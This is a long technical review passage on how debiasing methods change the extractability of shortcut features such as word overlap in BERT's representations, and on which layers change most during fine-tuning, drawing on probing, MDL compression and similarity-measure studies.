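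### Three biases as probing tasks

Mendelson and Belinkov used MNLI, FEVER and SNLI, an entailment dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In MNLI and SNLI, the first sentence of a pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. Each probing task is a yes-or-no question about the pair that a short program could answer:

- Negative words: does the hypothesis, or the claim in FEVER, contain at least one of 27 words such as "no", "never" or "isn't"?
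- Overlap: do all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, in any order?
- Subsequence: is the hypothesis a subsequence of the premise, as "the lawyer slept" is of "The judge near the lawyer slept"?

In the training data, negative words tend to occur with contradiction, and the other two properties with entailment. The questions don't include the correct label, so the answer can be "yes" whether or not the shortcut gives the right label for a pair.

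Only a minority of pairs have each property. Mendelson and Belinkov kept all the pairs with a given property and drew an equal number from the rest, so guessing gives 50% accuracy and the frequency of the bias in the dataset does not affect the score. For subsequences in MNLI, this left 5,432 pairs for training the probe and only 154 for testing, so a two-point difference in test accuracy is about three pairs.

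The probe is linear and takes the pooled [CLS] vector as input, with the encoder frozen. The pooled vector is the top layer's [CLS] vector after it passes through one more small layer.

Most MNLI pairs with complete overlap are entailments, so a probe could partly infer overlap from the model's predicted label, which the top [CLS] vector presumably contains. Mendelson and Belinkov checked for this by splitting the probing sets by label. They say the trends were the same but don't give the numbers.

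### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Accuracy hardly separates the fine-tuned models, because most probes score around 90% or more. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also used a measure that Voita and Titov (2020) proposed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose a sender has the vectors and the labels, while a receiver has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits the sender would need to transmit the labels.

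If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total has to include the cost of communicating it. Online coding covers this cost indirectly:

1. The sender and receiver agree on the type of probe, its random seed and the training procedure.
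2. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Both retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and they continue in this way until the last block.

For S blocks, the total length is

L_online = t_1 log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(y_(t_i+1), …, y_(t_(i+1)) | x_(t_i+1), …, x_(t_(i+1)))

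Here t_i is the number of labels sent after i blocks, p_i is the probe trained on those labels, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. Compression compares this with the cost of sending all n labels without the representation:

C = n log₂ K / L_online

For example, 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits to encode without the representation. Mendelson and Belinkov's first block is 2% of the data, which here is 20 labels and takes 20 bits. If the other 980 labels take 292.5 bits, the total is 312.5 bits and the compression is 3.2. Compression is high only if the probe predicts well after seeing a few examples, so it measures how easily a probe can learn to read a property, which is called the property's extractability.

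Voita and Titov show that probes with similar accuracy can have very different description lengths. They probed the first layer of ELMo for parts of speech, then for arbitrary tags they had assigned to each word. Accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the arbitrary ones, but the description lengths were 96,000 and 515,000 bits.

A variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, led to the same conclusions. Researchers still use both variational and online codes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that online coding gives much tighter estimates.

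### Three ways to use a bias model

Every debiasing method in the experiment relies on a weak bias model that picks up the shortcut. This can be a classifier that sees only hand-picked features such as overlap, a BERT trained on a small sample, or TinyBERT, a network with 4.4 million parameters. The methods differ in how the bias model affects the main model's training:

- Product of experts, the method behind DePoE, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training.
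- Debiased focal loss multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − p_b)^γ, where p_b is the probability that the bias model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p_b = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with p_b = 0.2 has a weight of 0.64.
- Confidence regularisation first trains an ordinary BERT as a teacher. A new BERT then learns to match the teacher's probabilities, but with less confidence on examples that the bias model finds easy.

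All three methods change which predictions the training rewards. None of them penalises the [CLS] vector for containing information about overlap.

### More robust and more readable

The table shows some of the MNLI results, averaged over five training runs. The HANS columns give accuracy only on anti-biased pairs, in which the hypothesis has the property but does not follow from the premise.

| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
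|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BERT | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts (TinyBERT) | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation (small sample) | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Focal loss (small sample) | 4.1 | 57.1% | 3.9 | 38.4% |
| Focal loss (TinyBERT, trained jointly) | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

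Ordinary fine-tuning makes the subsequence property much easier to read, raising compression from 1.9 to 3.2, and debiasing raises compression further. The model with the highest compression, 4.7, is also the most robust. Its accuracy on anti-biased pairs is 57.6%, compared with 6.5% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model. The probe's accuracy rises only from 91.3% to 95.1% between the same two models, which would be weak evidence with 154 test pairs.

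All eight debiased models have higher compression than the fine-tuned baseline on both properties, overlap and subsequence. Compression on both also rose when Mendelson and Belinkov made the debiasing stronger by raising γ in the focal loss from 1 to 4, with no other setting changed.

The absolute compression values probably need rescaling. A probe at chance should have a compression of about 1, but the untrained BERT scores 1.4 on overlap with an accuracy of only 59.7%. It also scores 1.4 on word-order shift, where Jawahar and colleagues found their untrained BERT at chance. A likely explanation is that the calculation divided a length in bits by one in nats, the natural-logarithm units that machine-learning software normally uses, which would inflate every value by a factor of 1.44. The pre-trained model's compression of 1.9 fits this explanation, because a probe that is 77.4% accurate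 and equally confident about every pair would have a compression of 1.3, and 1.3 × 1.44 is 1.9. If so, the rise from 3.2 to 4.7 is really from about 2.2 to 3.3, and the comparison between models is unaffected.

To test whether debiasing makes information in general easier to extract, Mendelson and Belinkov ran nine of the ten SentEval tasks on the models trained on MNLI. The differences between debiased and ordinary fine-tuned models were small and mostly within the variation between runs. For tense, for example, the debiased models averaged 2.52 and the ordinary ones 2.38. But the debiased average was slightly higher on all nine tasks, so a small general effect is possible.

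### Seven correlations and some exceptions

Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated the debiased models' compression with their gains on out-of-distribution tests:

| Property | Training data | Debiased models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negative words | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 |
| Negative words | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 |
| Overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 |
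| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but with so few models none is significant at the 5% level. They are therefore weaker evidence than the comparison with the fine-tuned baseline. The correlations suggest that more robust models tend to have more readable biases, but do not show how strong the tendency is.

The negative correlation comes from a case in which debiasing did little to improve robustness. Compression for negative words in MNLI rose from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85, which means the bias became easier to extract. Accuracy on a hard test set, made up of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, was 76.7% before debiasing and between 75.6% and 77.8% after.

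On SNLI, by contrast, two debiased models had lower compression than the ordinary fine-tuned model, which scored 4.6 for overlap and 5.4 for subsequence. Confidence regularisation scored 4.2 and 4.4, and the focal loss with a separately trained TinyBERT scored 4.1 and 4.5. Both were still more accurate on anti-biased HANS pairs, so a model can become more robust without its bias becoming easier to extract. On the overlap pairs, for instance, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 62.0% with confidence regularisation and to 55.7% with the focal loss.

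On FEVER, compression for negative words rose in all seven debiased models, but only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. In four of them, the rise was smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.10.

### A model may need overlap in order to discount it

Mendelson and Belinkov note that a more readable bias isn't necessarily a bad sign. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) develops this into an explanation by classifying features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label.

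The director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, since replacing "Spielberg" doesn't change whether the review is favourable. Word overlap has high necessity because replacing a shared word usually breaks the entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor". Overlap has low sufficiency because many pairs with high overlap are not entailments. Even an ideal model has to identify which words match before it can check whether their order changes the meaning.

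On this account, a probe can detect overlap from the combinations that a good model needs. For example, a probe can detect "not" from a vector that represents "not good". Features with low necessity should become harder to detect once they no longer predict the label.

Joshi and colleagues first tested this with small recurrent networks on sequences of ten integers. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two integers matched, whether or not the sequence contained a 2. In the other, a 2 in the sequence reversed the label. They varied how strongly the 2 correlated with the label in the training data. As the correlation weakened, the 2 became harder to read from the network in the first task but stayed easy to read in the second, even with no correlation at all.

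They then trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI, once with its natural overlap bias and once with an artificial one. For the artificial bias, they added or deleted "!!" at the end of hypotheses, leaving the labels alone, until a quarter of the examples contained it and 90% of those were ones labelled "neutral". Compression came out as follows:

| Training method | Overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
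| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Probes can read overlap from the debiased models at least as well as before debiasing, as in BERT. The punctuation result clearly supports the explanation only for subsampling, which removes the correlation from the data. Product of experts lowers compression a little and the focal loss does not lower it at all, so some debiasing methods apparently leave even a useless feature in the model.

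Joshi and colleagues also removed overlap from the vectors by repeatedly deleting the direction that best predicted it. The probe's accuracy dropped only after about 300 rounds, and accuracy on anti-biased pairs then dropped sharply too. Removing the punctuation did not cause a similar drop.

This account explains why overlap remains readable, but it explains less well why debiasing makes overlap more readable. One possibility is that an ordinary model can predict "entailment" almost directly from overlap, so its top vector mainly reflects the prediction. A debiased model has to treat some pairs with high overlap differently, which may keep overlap and the prediction more distinct. Neither team tested this explanation.

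### Training against the bias in the vectors

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) replicated the main result in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* with three existing debiasing methods, which raised compression for the subsequence property on MNLI from 3.21 to between 3.66 and 4.03. Their own method, DCT, was a counterexample, lowering compression to 2.76. It also had the highest accuracy on HANS, at 68.3% compared with 61.2% for ordinary BERT, and did not lower accuracy on MNLI.

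DCT adds a loss on the vectors themselves. It pulls together examples that have the same label but different biased features, and pushes apart examples that have similar biased features but different labels, so sharing a biased feature no longer makes two vectors similar.

The increase that Mendelson and Belinkov found therefore comes from particular training methods and isn't necessary for robustness. But DCT doesn't remove the bias. A probe on its vectors still detects subsequences with 89.0% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for ordinary BERT. This is compatible with the argument that a good model needs some information about overlap, though perhaps less than the other methods leave in the vector.

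More recent work on images also suggests that removing a bias after training is difficult. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tests a method that replaces the 100 coordinates most related to gender, race or age in a 512-number vector. Probes for these attributes lost less than 1% of their accuracy, so the information was evidently spread across many more coordinates. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), a linear classifier on unmodified features reached 38.7% accuracy on the worst group in a car-recognition test. The same kind of classifier scored between 3.2% and 11.3% after each of three methods removed supposedly biased features. These are vision models with social or background biases, so the results apply only loosely to overlap bias in BERT.

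### What a debiased top layer "ignores"

Although DeRC trains layer 4 to take over the shortcut, its gains on HANS and PAWS don't show that its top layer has stopped encoding overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test DeRC, but their results show that the final classifier can give overlap little weight while its input vector still contains overlap in an easily extractable form.

Experiments on gender bias show how much the final classifier can matter. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The model recognised women more reliably than men in occupations with many women, and men more reliably than women in occupations with few. The correlation between this gap and the share of women was 0.76. Training on a subsample with equal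 numbers of men and women in each occupation reduced the correlation to 0.32, but compression for gender fell only from 4.12 to 3.57.

They then froze the encoder and retrained only the classification layer on the original, unbalanced data. The correlation went back up to 0.70, so most of the improvement had evidently been in that layer. A similar test for shortcuts would be to freeze a DeRC model, retrain its top classifier on ordinary QQP data, and see how far its PAWS score falls.

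Debiasing does not always raise compression for gender. Balancing the data by repeating examples raised it to 8.52, whereas deleting names and gendered words from the biographies lowered it to 1.70. Orgad and colleagues note the difference from Mendelson and Belinkov's results but do not explain it. Joshi and colleagues' distinction may partly explain the difference, since a person's gender is not necessary for identifying their occupation.

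High compression is also a poor guide to how much a model relies on a feature. *Representation biases* (2025) reviews evidence that a network's vectors tend to over-represent simple features and features learned early, compared with other features the network also uses. This may be part of why overlap stands out in the [CLS] vector.

Mendelson and Belinkov probed only one vector per model, at the top, so their results don't show in which layer overlap becomes readable or which layers debiasing changes. Overlap might be equally readable in the middle layers of all their models, with ordinary fine-tuning obscuring it near the top and debiasing preserving it. Debiasing might also move information into [CLS] that was already present in the other tokens' vectors. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies description-length probes for gender across a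 model's layers. Probing for overlap in the same way, on every layer of an ordinary and a debiased BERT, would distinguish these possibilities.

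## Which layers change during fine-tuning

Researchers still don't know which layers debiasing changes, but they know more about ordinary fine-tuning. Since 2020, several teams have compared BERT's layers before and after fine-tuning and consistently found the largest changes near the top. This matters because most experiments on syntax and meaning used a pre-trained BERT, while those on shortcuts used a fine-tuned one. If the low layers hardly change, findings about them can carry over between the two models, but findings about the top layers may not.

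The reason the upper layers change most is less clear. A new task may require changes specifically in those layers, or they may receive larger updates because they are closest to the loss. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tests this with a control that equalizes the relative size of updates across layers.

### Measuring the change in a layer

The most direct method is to train a probe on a layer before fine-tuning, train a new one on the same layer afterwards, and compare their accuracies. This shows what happened to one chosen property, but it can miss other changes. For example, if fine-tuning turns every vector h into Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, a new linear probe with weights WA⁻¹ instead of W can give exactly the same answers.

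Similarity measures don't need labels. Researchers run the same inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning and collect one layer's vectors in two matrices, X (before) and Y (after), with one row per input. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within X, does the same within Y, and correlates the two sets of results. The score is high if inputs that were close together before fine-tuning are still close together afterwards.

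Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) follows the same idea. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed it for comparing neural networks. After subtracting each column's mean, it computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the dot products between inputs form the same pattern in both models, and 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common. The amount of change is 1 − CKA.

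Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of vectors remain after the best possible rotation. As *Geometric Stability* (2026) sets out, the calculation first centres both matrices and scales them to a norm of 1. It then finds the matrix R, a rotation or reflection, that brings Y closest to X:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YR‖ = √(2 − 2Σσ_i)

The σ_i are the singular values of YᵀX. The distance is 0 if the two sets match exactly after rotation, and √2 (about 1.41) if they are unrelated.

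Both CKA and Procrustes distance ignore shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling of the vectors. This makes sense for separately trained networks, whose coordinates would not be expected to match. It is more of a drawback for fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained model's weights. If fine-tuning only rotated layer 9's vectors, both measures would show no change there, even though layer 10 would receive quite different input.

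Invertible linear maps don't affect canonical correlation analysis (CCA), even if they stretch some directions and shrink others. SVCCA drops the weakest directions before applying CCA. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that this makes SVCCA sensitive to some stretching, because stretching can change which directions it keeps.

CKA can also miss changes in weak directions. Suppose a layer's vectors vary along two directions with singular values of 10 and 1, and fine-tuning erases the weaker one. A probe for a property stored in that direction would fall to chance. The Procrustes distance would be 0.10, but 1 − CKA would be only 0.00005, because CKA squares the singular values, so the strong direction dominates. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA and CCA often performed poorly in its tests, while Procrustes distance consistently performed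 well.

All these measures compare a layer's outputs, which also depend on every layer below it. Small changes in the low layers can add up, so layer 12's output can change most even if its own weights did not change most.

### MNLI, SQuAD and parsing

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT-base separately on three tasks: MNLI; SQuAD, in which the model marks the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage; and dependency parsing, in which it links each word to the word it depends on. They repeated the eight edge-probing tasks of Tenney, Xia and colleagues. The table gives the pre-trained model's F1 score on five of them and the change after fine-tuning. For comparison, the last column gives the difference for a probe that sees only the word vectors entering the encoder.

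| Probing task | Pre-trained | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing | Word vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −9.0 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −24.1 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −13.6 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −5.8 |
| Relations | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −20.7 |

The largest drop in probing score across the eight tasks is 2.9 points, and scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is "a conservative process" that doesn't erase BERT's linguistic knowledge. But an edge probe that mixes all the layers can use information in layer 6 that has disappeared from layer 12, so its score is weak evidence about the top layers alone.

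To locate the changes, they applied RSA to 5,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences, using cosine similarity to compare each pair. They pre-trained BERT from scratch three times and fine-tuned each copy so that the result would not depend on one run. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even layer 11 had a similarity of 0.84 with its pre-trained version. Fine-tuning on SQuAD left the layers up to 7 almost unchanged, but similarity fell steeply in the layers above. Fine-tuning on parsing changed the representations as early as layers 4 and 5.

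The amount of change also depends on the input. The MNLI model differed from the pre-trained one considerably more on MNLI sentence pairs than on Wikipedia sentences, though still mainly in the top layers. The 0.84 therefore understates how much fine-tuning changed layer 11 for the kind of input the model was fine-tuned on.

RSA doesn't show whether a task needs these changes, so Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only the rest. MNLI accuracy fell significantly only when the freezing reached the last two layers, and SQuAD scores fell when three or fewer layers could change. They also removed the upper layers and fine-tuned what was left. The paper's text says three layers were enough for nearly full accuracy on MNLI and five for SQuAD, but a figure caption gives layer 6 for both. MNLI's ordinary validation set has the same shortcuts as its training set, so some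 of the shortened model's accuracy may come from word overlap.

### Putting single layers back

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, used the 24-layer BERT-large and examined attention separately from the layers' outputs. Each layer has 16 attention heads, each with its own weights. If P is the distribution of one head's weights for a token before fine-tuning, Q the one afterwards and R their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

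D_JS = ½ D_KL(P‖R) + ½ D_KL(Q‖R)

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They averaged this over tokens, heads and examples. For the outputs, they used the SVCCA distance, which is 1 minus the average canonical correlation. Attention changed sharply only in the last layers, while the outputs also changed in the intermediate ones.

They noted that higher layers' outputs have gone through more transformations, so those outputs should differ more. Their next experiment partly avoids this problem by resetting one layer of a fine-tuned model to its pre-trained weights and measuring how much the model's final output changes. Resetting any layer from 0 to 10 had little effect, while resetting an intermediate or late layer had more. This is better evidence that the later layers' own weights matter, but it tests only one layer at a time, so several small changes in the low layers could still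 matter together.

The task doesn't fully determine how the top layers change. When Hao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same data with different random seeds, the models differed most in the upper layers. On MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, their attention began to diverge around layer 9 and their outputs around layer 13. Some of the change in the top layers is therefore probably arbitrary, meaning that another run would solve the task just as well with different vectors.

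### Pooling and the number of updates

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained 390 linear probes on BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They probed each layer's [CLS] vector and, separately, the average of its token vectors.

Fine-tuning BERT on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, appears to have made information about word order easier to read from the [CLS] vector. Accuracy on word-order shift using this vector rose by an average of 4.7 points in layers 7 to 12, compared with 0.1 in the layers below. With the averaged vectors, the upper layers gained only 1.5 points. Much of the information was evidently already in the other tokens before fine-tuning.

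The attention weights support this explanation. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA by classifying from the first token (RoBERTa's equivalent of [CLS]), that token's attention spread over more tokens in the last three layers. Its attention changed little when they classified from the average of all token representations instead.

Fine-tuning BERT on the sentiment task SST-2 lowered probing accuracy for word order in layers 7 to 12 by 4.6 points on [CLS] and 3.2 points on the averaged vectors, so pooling doesn't explain most of the [CLS] drop. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the information had disappeared or had only become inaccessible to a linear probe.

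Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, found that such comparisons also depend heavily on dataset size. They fine-tuned BERT-base for up to five epochs on full datasets and on small samples from them. The table shows the change in accuracy on word-order shift, in percentage points.

| Layer | Pre-trained accuracy | MNLI, 393,000 examples | MNLI, 7,000 | QQP, 364,000 examples | QQP, 7,000 |
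|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.6% | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| 7 | 75.9% | −7.9 | −1.7 | −12.6 | −1.6 |
| 11 | 82.4% | −17.3 | −6.5 | −27.0 | −3.8 |
| 12 | 83.2% | −19.5 | −8.8 | −29.1 | −5.7 |

The full datasets contain more varied examples, but training on them also involves many more weight updates. To separate these two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on the full data for one epoch and gave the smaller samples the same number of updates. The gap nearly disappeared, with word-order accuracy at layer 12 reaching 73.3% after training on all of QQP and 73.2% after training on 7,000 pairs. The number of updates, rather than the variety of examples, seems to explain most of the difference.

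They also argue that different tasks have similar effects when the datasets are the same size, but their results only partly support this. With 7,000 examples each, fine-tuning on MNLI lowered word-order accuracy at layer 12 by 8.8 points, while fine-tuning on CoLA raised it by 6.1. The task therefore still affects the direction of the change, even though the number of updates affects its size.

These drops are much larger than any in the edge-probing results, even though both teams fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI. One likely reason is that the word-order probe classifies a whole sentence from one layer, whereas an edge probe uses only the representations of particular words. Fine-tuning can apparently preserve most information about individual words while making word order much harder to decode from the top layers.

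After full fine-tuning on QQP, word-order accuracy at layer 12 was 54.1%, barely above chance. Word order rarely matters for recognising duplicates in QQP, so the model may have learned a shortcut that ignores it. This fits BERT's poor results on PAWS, where the answer often depends on word order. But none of these studies tested whether restoring the word-order information would improve PAWS accuracy.

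### Labels move apart

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied how fine-tuning rearranges examples with different labels. Their method, DirectProbe, groups examples into non-overlapping clusters that each contain only one label. It then measures the gap between two clusters by finding the flat boundary that separates them with the widest margin.

The table covers BERT-base's last layer on a task with 40 labels for the functions of prepositions. It shows the average change in each label's distance to its nearest neighbour, and the accuracy of a probe for these labels.

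| Fine-tuned on | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.8% |
| Preposition functions | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Preposition roles, a related task | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech tagging treats all prepositions alike, so it makes sense that fine-tuning on it pulled the 40 preposition labels together. Distances would also grow if fine-tuning only made all vectors longer, but that can't explain why they shrank for all 40 labels here. Zhou and Srikumar found it surprising that fine-tuning BERT on the preposition task itself moved the labels apart, because a flat boundary could already separate them in the pre-trained model.

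Fine-tuning moved the labels much less in the lower layers than in the upper ones. In a two-dimensional projection for part-of-speech tagging, the shifts of the label centres ranged from −3 to 3 in layer 2 and from −12 to 13 in layer 12. The labels in the upper layers kept part of their original arrangement, since the distances between them before and after fine-tuning were correlated, with a coefficient above 0.5.

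Fine-tuning also made the arrangement of the training examples less like that of the test examples. In a smaller BERT, the correlation between the two arrangements fell from 0.82 to 0.44 on preposition functions, the only case in which fine-tuning lowered probe accuracy. This is only one case, but it is consistent with Uselis and Oh's suggestion that the last layer of an image classifier adapts too closely to its training data.

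Zhou and Srikumar said their analysis did not show why higher layers change more. Merchant and colleagues had suggested that optimisation might be the cause, because the error signal weakens as it passes from the loss to the lower layers.

### 240 runs, measured at seven depths

Billa measured the pattern in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They include BERT, RoBERTa, several models that predict the next word, and two models that aren't Transformers, Mamba and RWKV. The training objectives were:

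- predicting hidden words or the next word, as in pre-training
- restoring longer hidden stretches of text
- SimCSE, which pulls together two slightly different vectors for the same sentence and pushes apart those of different sentences
- Barlow Twins, which also matches two versions of a sentence's vector but discourages redundant coordinates
- for BERT only, next-sentence prediction

In each run, Billa passed 290 inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the token vectors at seven depths, from 10% to 100% of the way up the stack. A straight line fitted to the seven Procrustes distances summarises how they change with depth. A slope of 0.265, for example, means the fitted distance rises by 0.265 from the bottom of the model to the top.

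The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 main runs without the equal-step control and close to zero (−0.03) in the other. Replacing the original 290 inputs with Wikipedia sentences lowered BERT's slope on hidden words from 0.265 to 0.207 but did not change the order of the objectives.

The 190 runs are not fully independent, because they consist of 38 combinations of model and objective, each trained in five ways. Two of the five favour change in the upper layers by design, since one freezes the bottom half of the model and the other uses lower learning rates for lower layers. A positive slope also doesn't always mean that the distance rises steadily from layer to layer. When Pythia-160m, a next-word model, was trained on SimCSE, the slope was 0.418 even though the distance was about 1.17 in the middle layers and 0.57 in the last one.

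Billa also reports that the last layer accounts for about 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2 (41.4% and 98.0% in the detailed table). These are shares of the change at the seven measured depths, averaged over objectives and training methods, and they depend on measuring change with CKA. In GPT-2's standard next-word run, the last layer's share is 99% by CKA but only 62% by Procrustes distance. For BERT-base trained on hidden words, the share is 44% by CKA and 27% by Procrustes distance. The lower layers of GPT-2 do change, but in ways that CKA barely detects.

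### Equal steps in every layer

If later layers simply receive larger updates, a rising profile says little about how a model organises information. Billa tested this by rescaling each layer's update after every training step:

W_new = W + τ (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) ΔW, with τ = 0.001

Here W is all of a layer's weights and ΔW is the update the optimiser computes. The control rescales ΔW, without changing its direction, so that every layer moves by 0.1% of the norm of its weights. For example, if a layer's weights have a norm of 100 and ΔW has a norm of 0.02, the control makes the update five times as large.

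The slopes for some of the runs were:

| Model | Objective | Standard | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Hidden words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| BERT-base | SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| GPT-2 | Next word | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| OPT-125m | Next word | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | Next word | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | Next word | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Next word | 0.174 | 0.265 |

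In BERT, the slope persisted on all four objectives that Billa tested with equal steps. Among the smaller models, the slope seemed to depend on how the attention and feed-forward sublayers are arranged. In BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, the feed-forward sublayer takes the output of the attention sublayer, and the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 runs. In Pythia and CodeGen, the two sublayers process the same input in parallel, and the slope stayed clearly positive in only 2 of 8. This difference did not hold in the larger models, where Pythia had the steeper slope. Billa concludes that the rising profile has several causes, whose importance varies with the model's architecture, objective and size.

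A slope near zero after the control doesn't prove that update size caused the original slope. SimCSE gives the low layers of next-word models almost no error signal. Billa explains that steps of equal size then amplify what is mostly noise, which changes the low layers a lot for no useful reason.

The full profiles show more than the slopes. These are the Procrustes distances at the seven depths:

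| Run | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, hidden words, standard | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| BERT, hidden words, equal steps | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| BERT, SimCSE, standard | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| BERT, SimCSE, equal steps | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
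| Pythia-160m, next word, standard | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-160m, next word, equal steps | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

With equal steps, BERT's slope on hidden words barely changes, but its profile becomes much flatter relative to the last layer. At 10% depth, the distance is a fifth of the last layer's under standard training and 57% of it with equal steps. Unequal updates therefore seem to explain much of why BERT's low layers normally change so little. The runs also differ in length (three epochs for standard training, one with equal steps), and the equal-step run changed the model about twice as much overall.

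The steeper slope on SimCSE is even less informative, because it hardly reflects a stronger concentration of change near the output. With equal steps, most of the rise occurs below 25% depth. The top four measurements are almost the same and close to the maximum of 1.41, so the control seems to have drastically changed nearly the whole model. Pythia's slope of zero likewise obscures a rise and fall in the amount of change, which peaks at 40% depth.

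Even if every layer's weights move by the same proportion, the output of layer 12 reflects the changes in all twelve layers. This accumulation might explain part of the slope that remains in BERT. It can't fully explain the pattern in every model, because in Pythia the difference shrinks again towards the top. Resetting one layer at a time in an equal-step model, as Hao and colleagues did after ordinary fine-tuning, would help to separate the effect of a layer's own changes from the effect of changes in earlier layers.

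The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. In a small additional experiment, Billa placed adapters (small trainable add-ons) either in the layers that had changed most or in randomly chosen ones. For BERT predicting hidden words, random placement gave the lower loss (2.31 versus 2.44).

### From self-supervised objectives to classifiers

An ordinary BERT classifier for QQP or MNLI starts with a new, randomly initialised output layer. All of Billa's runs used the model's existing output layer or none at all, with labels taken from the text itself. The earlier BERT studies did fine-tune with new output layers and also found the largest changes near the top, but they didn't equalise the updates. Applying the equal-step result to ordinary classifiers is therefore an inference.

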